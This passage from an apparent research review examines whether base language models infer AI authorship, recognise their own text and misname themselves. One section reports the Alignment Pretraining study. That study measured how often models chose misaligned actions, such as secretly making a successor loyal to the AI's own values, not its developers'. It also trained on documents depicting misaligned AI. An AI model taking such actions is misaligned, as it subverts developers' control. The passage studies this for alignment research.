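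The evidence from models without assistant training is thinner. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of models before task-specific tuning, reports that models given a person's description of their own personality answered a personality questionnaire much as that person had. They still scored low on agreeableness and openness whatever the description, so the prompt only partly determined the inferred character. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024) had base models write social media posts from a liberal or conservative viewpoint, then compared the emotions and moral language in those posts with those of liberals and conservatives. The prompt described the viewpoint but contained no text that could contradict it, so the study can't show which a model would follow if the two conflicted.

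### Measuring the cost of a wrong name

True bylines probably help a base model predict text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) trained a model called Grover on news articles with separate fields for details such as the author, date and website. Having these details lowered Grover's perplexity on new articles by 0.6 to 0.9 points. That is the combined effect of all the fields, and the website and date may account for most of it.

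*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes measuring the opposite case, by making a model assume that one person wrote a text and seeing how much worse it predicts the text when someone else wrote it. It would do this by editing the model's internal activity, but a simpler version needs only a prompt. A researcher could put the right name, a wrong name and an unknown name above the same unpublished essay and record a base model's log-probability for each token. If conditioning theory is right, the wrong name should lower the log-probabilities most in the opening sentences, and the effect should fade as the text provides more evidence of who wrote it. Under surface association, the name could keep distorting the model's predictions for as long as it stays in the context.

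## Whether models conclude that an AI wrote the text

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, a tuned model, the title "The future of AI" and let it write the article at temperature zero. It produced a bland piece about jobs, misuse and staying informed. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed the line with "an AI writer".

They took this as a sign that the model had come to expect AI authors, at least for articles about AI. Conditioning theory predicts that models will infer an AI author more often when AI systems have written more of the training data, when the prompt has a late date, and when the text is unusually good or strange.

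The example is weak evidence for this. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that text-davinci-002's tuning may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. The article was also about AI, and human journalists have often ended such articles by revealing that a program wrote them. When the same line came directly after the title, the model completed it with "Sophia" instead. The model's own prose may have changed its estimate of who wrote the article, or a line about authorship at the end of an article may be more typical of AI-written ones. "Sophia" is also ambiguous, since it is the name of a well-known humanoid robot. The researchers got the same outputs when they repeated the test that day, but different ones later, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model.

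Hubinger and colleagues also infer that most of the model's probability was on an AI author by the end. That doesn't follow from a sample at temperature zero, which shows only the top candidate at each step. The probability of a human author is split among thousands of names. If a model gives human authors 90% of the probability in total, but no name more than 1%, the single phrase "an AI writer" would still come first with 5%.

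### GPT-4 base and its own output

GPT-4 base sometimes commented on its own text without being given any such line to complete. Janus described cases in which it complained that the text was gibberish and scolded the user for letting it generate the text, so it apparently treated the text as its own. Earlier base models had also written about their own situation.

In the same sessions, the text tended to start describing itself and Loom, the branching interface that janus used, although the prompt had mentioned neither. This happened sooner with GPT-4 base than with earlier models, and sooner when the text was coherent.

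Conditioning theory can naturally explain the complaints. People and language models make different kinds of mistakes, so a passage with errors typical of generated text is evidence that a machine wrote it. This explanation works less well for the coherent text. A model could perhaps have detected that someone was steering the story, but a simpler explanation is that janus was doing the steering.

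In at least one long session, janus generated four continuations of 100 tokens at a time and chose which to follow. This makes rare events much easier to find. If each continuation had a 5% chance of mentioning that a machine wrote the text, a round of four would include at least one mention about 19% of the time, and 20 rounds would include at least one about 98% of the time. janus acknowledges that choosing continuations for qualities such as interest and consistency often led towards text that described itself. In that session, janus probably selected against this theme and got only indirect allusions to it. The outputs are unpublished, so nobody else can count how often any of this happened.

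In another of janus's observations, GPT-4 base often became as repetitive and predictable as a tuned model when the prompt contained text by one. This observation doesn't depend on the model saying anything about authorship. The model may have inferred what kind of author it was continuing, or it may only have copied the style.

### How often base models write as an AI

The most systematic counts come from *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which sampled tens of thousands of continuations from two small base models, Pythia-410M and OLMo2-1B, at many points in their training. The prompts covered ten topics, such as whether "you" are conscious or have feelings. Each topic appeared in five forms, including a plain question and answer and the start of a story in which somebody asks a chatbot the question.

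Pythia wrote as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15%). Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The model usually continued as a person, such as an interviewee answering a reporter. OLMo2 wrote as an AI in 765 of 40,000 continuations (about 1.9%), but 74% of these came from the chatbot story, where the prompt had already introduced a machine as the speaker. With the plain question, OLMo2's rate was 0.8%.

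OLMo2 wrote about an AI much more often than it wrote as one. About 29% of its continuations referred to an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied", though several prompts had already mentioned a machine. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern, and the rate of writing as an AI rose from 1.8% in the final base model to 31% in the tuned one. The rate fell to 7% when Šekrst gave the tuned model the same prompts without the special markers that indicate the start of an assistant's turn.

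These results fit conditioning theory fairly well. People wrote most of the text in which the question "Are you conscious?" is followed by an answer, so a base model should answer as a person unless the prompt suggests that a machine is answering. Surface association predicts the same thing, since the word "chatbot" in a prompt makes chatbot phrases more likely.

### AI text in the training data

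Šekrst expected OLMo2 to learn to speak like a chatbot from the web itself, because its training data include chatbot transcripts and discussions of them. But the rate at which OLMo2 wrote as an AI stopped rising early in training, and only fluctuated over the trillions of tokens that followed.

Phrase counts help explain why. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. It occurs 742 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo2's data, and 1,737 times in an instruction-tuning collection of only about 0.65 billion tokens. The phrase is therefore thousands of times more common per token in the tuning data than in Dolma.

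The counts don't fully explain the difference between the two base models. Šekrst found 1,415 phrases like "the chatbot said" in Dolma and 138 in the Pile, but Dolma is almost seven times larger, so these phrases are only about 1.5 times as common there. OLMo2 is also larger than Pythia and was trained on far more text, so it may be better at recognizing that a story is about a chatbot.

Another test gave the models the fragment "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible next words. The final OLMo2 base model put 96% of their combined probability on "access" and 0.1% on "feelings". After instruction tuning, each of these two words had about a quarter. Šekrst attributes the base model's preference to ordinary English, since people often write that they don't have access to something. Pythia's probabilities were similar even though its training data never contained the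 opening phrase, which supports this explanation. But "access" is also a plausible continuation for an AI, since chatbots often write that they don't have access to current information. The result therefore can't show whether the first half of the fragment affected OLMo2's prediction.

None of these tests asked a base model to attribute an existing text. One of the five forms came closer, with prompts such as "The sentence 'I am conscious' was generated by". Šekrst classified the continuations by whether they asserted or denied an inner life, not by the source they named. The continuations are all public, so counting how often each model named a person or a machine would be easy. The word "generated" would favour a machine, so running the same prompts with "written" would make a useful comparison.

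### Calling themselves ChatGPT

Most counts of how often models give another model's name come from tuned models. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked a range of them short questions about identity, and about 8% of the answers gave a name that wasn't the model's own, most often ChatGPT or Claude. In a similar test, *Some models don't identify with their official name* found 64 models that consistently gave the right name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong name 77% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 39% of the time.

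According to the second of these posts, almost every early model would call itself ChatGPT, because its training data contained little other evidence of what a real AI assistant was like. A model should do this if it has inferred that an AI assistant is speaking but has to guess which one. But developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, and a model could pick up a wrong name from that text without inferring anything.

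### Recognising their own output

A model reads its own output as it writes. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a model might conclude that it was predicting itself. Anything it wrote next would then be a correct prediction, so the prediction task would no longer constrain it. They suspected that it is easier to recognise generated text than to produce text that can't be recognised as generated.

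So far, base models show little sign of recognising their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested for recognition by measuring the entropy of a model's predictions instead of asking the model. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it favours a few. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a tuned model, read its own answers to 20 prompts and four other tuned models' answers to the same prompts. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. The base version of the same model had almost the same entropy on all the answers.

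This comparison puts the base model at a slight disadvantage, because it read the tuned model's answers rather than its own. The tests on OLMo-3 32B avoid this problem by having each version read its own text. The base model again had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After instruction tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended the effect to text anywhere in the prompt, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

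Direct questions give the same result. In earlier tests, researchers showed Llama 3 8B single texts and asked whether it had written them. The tuned version gave "yes" a higher probability for its own texts than for human ones in 58% to 83% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The base version answered "yes" to nearly everything, and no more often for its own texts. When it had to choose which of two summaries was its own, it used their length but tended to attribute the longer one to the other author, even though its own summaries were longer.

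A base model's failure to recognise itself isn't strong evidence against conditioning theory. A good base model writes text that resembles its training data, so its output has few distinguishing features. The model also finished training before any of that output existed. A tuned model, by contrast, writes in one consistent style that its training has reinforced.

Base models do react to the unusual predictability of text sampled at low temperatures. G. and Lindsey found that the Llama base model's entropy stayed about level as it wrote at temperature 1 but fell steadily at lower temperatures, meaning that the model became more confident about what would follow. It may have learned only that predictable text tends to stay predictable, which is true of lists and legal notices as well as machine output.

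There is some evidence that tuned models make a comparison like the one in Bayes' rule. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare, and then judged whether it had written each one. In its ordinary assistant role, the average probability it gave for having written a summary was 89% for the librarian's and 5% for the pirate's. It also correctly identified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although they were very easy for it to predict, so predictability can't be the whole explanation.

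G. then had the model judge the summaries while playing each character. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of the model's answer was how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the ordinary assistant. G. interprets this as a test between two possible authors, with the assistant as the default alternative. The evidence is correlational, comes from one tuned model, and concerns which of the model's own voices wrote a text. A base model has no default voice to use as the alternative.

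### Asking a base model whether an AI wrote a text

The closest test of base models is *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles, and textbook summaries, along with AI versions of each. The students' messages had never been published, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

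Laubrock compared the answers with probes of the models' internal activity. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the answers didn't. They often pointed to an AI author more strongly for the human texts than for the AI ones. A general bias towards answering "human" couldn't cause this reversal, because it would affect all the texts equally. Tuning made the answers slightly worse on average.

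The models therefore had information that distinguished the two kinds of text but failed to use it correctly when asked. This resembles Llama 3 8B's mistake about length. The result doesn't show whether a base model uses the information in ordinary prediction, where it doesn't have to state an answer. Hu and Levy's comparison of questions with direct probability measurements is a good reason not to assume that a model's answers match its predictions.

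Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, raising the share from 50% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by four, whatever the text. Base models adjusted their odds in the right direction but by too little, while most tuned models adjusted theirs too much. A later date is supposed to work mainly by raising the share of AI authors a model expects. If base models under-react to a share they are told, they may react even less to one they have to infer from a date.

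A small amount of training can make these judgments better or worse. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's tuning data improved its answers on the newspaper and textbook collections but reversed them on the chat messages. Features more common in AI-written news are apparently more common in human-written chat.

### What tuned frontier models can detect

Recent tuned models are far better at this task. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Carbon directly whether AI wrote texts from 24 public collections, as they had used direct questions in their work on naming human authors. It identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people, matching Pangram 4.1, a commercial AI-text detector. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited human texts, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75%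 for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Text length probably explains some of the difference from an earlier result. In a pilot for Laubrock's study, four commercial models judged AI-written chat messages of 25 words, and none recognised more than 16% of them. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the messages. The texts in the collections used by Desai and colleagues average about 750 words, which gives a model far more evidence. Most of their models are also newer.

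Exposure to AI text also seems to matter, as conditioning theory predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose output is common on the web. They did much worse on models from eight other companies. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A model apparently needs a lot of exposure to another model's writing, or to writing about it, before it can identify the style.

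These results show that the information is available to a strong model, but not that the model uses it without being asked. Desai and colleagues' prompt named a human and an AI as the possible authors and asked for a list of evidence before the verdict. A base model continuing an article gets no such instruction. It might infer that an AI wrote the article and continue in the same style, or it might treat the style as one more way that people write. The two continuations could be almost identical, so a researcher would have to look for consequences of the inference, such as who the model names in a byline or whether it comments on how the text was produced.

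### Expectations about AI characters

If a model infers that an AI wrote the text, what it writes next depends on how it expects AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how far training data determine this expectation. They trained four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of data that differed only in what it contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

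The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the assistant's values instead of its developers'. The table shows how often each base model preferred the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

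| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers for particular situations. The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. Random choice between the two options would give 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text and on misaligned examples had little preference either way on the article questions and hadn't clearly learned to expect a dangerous AI.

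Part of the difference remained after tuning. With a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the tuned version of the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model after tuning, but more often before it. Testing only the tuned versions would therefore have given the wrong idea of what the base models predicted.

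Tice and colleagues call these expectations the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a certain persona. This matters for future-dated prompts because a model that inferred that an AI wrote the text in 2050 would have to rely on what people and earlier AI systems had said about AI. But the study tested how models behave when the prompt states that the speaker is an AI, so it doesn't show when a model would infer this itself.

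An informal experiment in *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* gives some idea of how a base model portrays AIs that weren't available before its training cutoff. DeepSeek v3.1 base continued the words "The following is a conversation between a Human and", followed by Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. The model generated 50 continuations for each name, from which typical ones were selected. Many were incoherent, and the rest included homework help, flattery of vague theories and a few film-style villains.

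Little in the published examples seems to come from a real future. In one, GPT-5 says "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", a stock phrase of earlier chatbots. Another conversation with GPT-5 is set in Boston in 2017, and one with Claude-5 is set in April 2024. The model apparently combined a future name with the chatbots and science fiction of its own time, as we would expect under either present-day imitation or a counterfactual present.

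In several conversations, the turns labelled "Human" also read as if a language model had written them. They praised the AI at length, and the AI returned the praise. The model may have inferred that an AI wrote the whole transcript, which is a reasonable guess for a modern conversation of this kind. It may also have copied one speaker's tone into the other's lines. The opening words had specified a human, so varying them could help separate the two explanations.

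### Stated dates and quality

Nobody appears to have tested the central prediction, which is that a base model becomes more likely to infer an AI author as the stated date gets later or the text gets better.

The closest evidence on dates comes from tuned models asked about authorship. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, this changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed its verdict on who had the ideas from human to AI in 29 cases and from AI to human in one.

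Both results are compatible with Bayes' rule. A strong detector gets so much evidence from the wording that a change in date rarely changes its verdict. Suppose the wording favours a human author by 10,000 to 1. Even if the new date raises the prior probability of an AI author from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the text is still almost certainly human. A weaker detector gets less evidence from the wording, so the date should affect its verdicts more, and it did. The final verdicts also wouldn't show any shift in probability too small to change them.

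Dates can mislead strong models too. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it fell before language models were in wide use. On human texts that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy was 35% when it made this argument, compared with about 80% overall. An old date often survives rewriting, so it is poor evidence of who chose the present wording, even though it is good evidence of when the original appeared. The date may not have caused the mistakes, since the model may have turned to it when the wording was hard to judge.

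Even this kind of indirect evidence is missing for quality. A test would have to separate quality from style, because the best-written texts in a modern collection may be the ones that sound most like a chatbot. Essays that people wrote before 2020, with marks from human graders, would avoid that. A researcher could put different years above each essay, add "This essay was written by" at the end, and compare the probabilities a base model gives to two phrases, such as "a student" and "a chatbot". To avoid the problem with the 2023 example, the phrases should be similar in length and the essays shouldn't be about AI. Conditioning theory predicts that the model will give "a chatbot" a higher relative probability after the best essays than after the worst ones when the year is 2026, but that the difference will be very small when it is 1990.

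Chess would make an even cleaner test, since a program can measure the quality of the moves. Researchers could give a base model a game labeled with a year and have it complete a sentence naming the winner. If the model has learned how chess changed, stronger play by the winner should raise the probability of a chess engine's name much more in a game dated 2022 than in one dated 1960. Surface association could also make engine names more likely for recent years, because engines appear more often near recent dates, but it wouldn't obviously make the effect of the year depend on how well the winner played.
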